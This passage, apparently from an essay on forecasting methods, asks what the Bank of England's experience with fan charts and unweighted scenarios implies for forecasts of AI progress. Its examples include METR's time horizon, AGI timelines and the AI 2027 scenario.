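These results have little bearing on Bernanke's objections. He had complained that the Bank's real fans were partly guesswork, but the fans in the game were correct, because the team produced them with the same model that generated the inflation figures. The participants were also paid to look at the charts, whereas the public mostly ignores them. And the paper compares fans with a single line, not with the scenarios that the Bank adopted. Its appendix lists questions about scenario charts, but the paper reports no answers.

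### Whether the scenarios covered the risks

In July, Bank staff tried another way of evaluating the April scenarios. In *Making scenarios add up*, Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) turned each scenario into a probability distribution around its path. They then looked for the mixture of the three scenarios that came closest to a reference distribution, which is an overall view of the risks from another source. For inflation, the reference distribution came from a survey in which British firms gave probabilities for the rate a year ahead.

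The best mixture had nearly two-thirds of its weight on B, one third on C and almost none on A. It covered 99% of the risks in the middle of the firms' distribution and on each side of it. Without C, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%. The team repeated the exercise for interest rates, using market prices as the reference. C mattered more there, raising coverage of the upper side from 41% to 94%.

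The weights measure how well each scenario matches the reference, not how likely the Bank thinks it is. Taylor's 95th percentile referred to energy prices and the firms' survey referred to inflation, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a reader of the April report could have treated scenario C as a one-in-twenty extreme or given it a third of the weight, and later found support for either reading in the Bank's own work.

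The method can reveal a gap in a set of scenarios only if there is a trustworthy distribution to compare them with. A central bank that has such a distribution could also publish it as a fan chart.

### What this leaves of fan charts for AI

The Bank gets a new inflation figure every month and can use two decades of forecast errors to set a fan's width. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an estimate of their spread from n errors has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) of the true spread. Twenty years of quarter-ahead forecasts provide 80 errors, so the standard error is 8%. The same period has only ten two-year-ahead forecasts that do not overlap, which raises the standard error to 22%. It would be about 41% for someone with three yearly forecasts of an AI benchmark score, and someone forecasting the arrival of AGI would have no past errors to use.

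Fan charts can still work for AI quantities that are measured regularly, such as company revenue or METR's time horizon, about a year ahead. The scored forecasts for 2025 provide some past errors for setting the width of the fan. Forecasters should probably make it wider than those errors suggest, since the inflation of 2022 showed that errors from calmer years can badly understate later ones. The measure may also stop working before the forecast period ends, as METR's did for time horizons above 16 hours.

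For a distant AI milestone, the width of a fan chart's bands has to come entirely from judgement, the part of the Bank's method that Bernanke trusted least. Publishing the distribution is still better than publishing a single date, which rests on the same judgement and shows less of it. But the chart needs a label such as "These bands show what the forecaster believes, not the size of past errors."

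In the game, fan charts helped keep people close to the bank's forecast after a miss, but this effect may be less desirable for AI forecasts. The bank's forecast was the best possible one, so people were right to stay close to it. When an AI forecast misses badly, readers may have good reason to move away from it.

### What this leaves of scenarios without probabilities

Scenarios do not require a record of past forecast errors, and they can show how one event leads to another. But if they have no probabilities attached, readers may take the middle scenario for the forecast or give too much weight to the most frightening one. If there is only one scenario, as with *AI 2027*, readers can easily take its date for the forecast.

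A probability for one detailed story would be too small to help much, but forecasters can give a probability for the group of outcomes that each story illustrates. In the earlier lognormal example, with a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, one story could stand for arrival before 2030 (just over a quarter), another for arrival in the 2030s (just under a half), and a third for arrival later or never (about a quarter). Readers could then see that the middle story represents the most likely group, but that the milestone will probably not arrive in the 2030s, by a small margin.

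Forecasters could also borrow the Bank's check for gaps, using an expert panel as the reference. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026 imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A set of scenarios in which AGI always arrives before 2035 would leave out at least four-fifths of the panel's probability. The panel may be wrong, but people who write such scenarios should say they disagree with it.

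The Bank's diagonal, in which two factors change together across scenarios, is also worth avoiding in AI forecasts. If the fast AI scenario always ends in disaster and the slow one always ends well, readers cannot separate the effect of speed from the effect of how well people control the AI. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem by including two endings, but it has no slower timeline for comparison.
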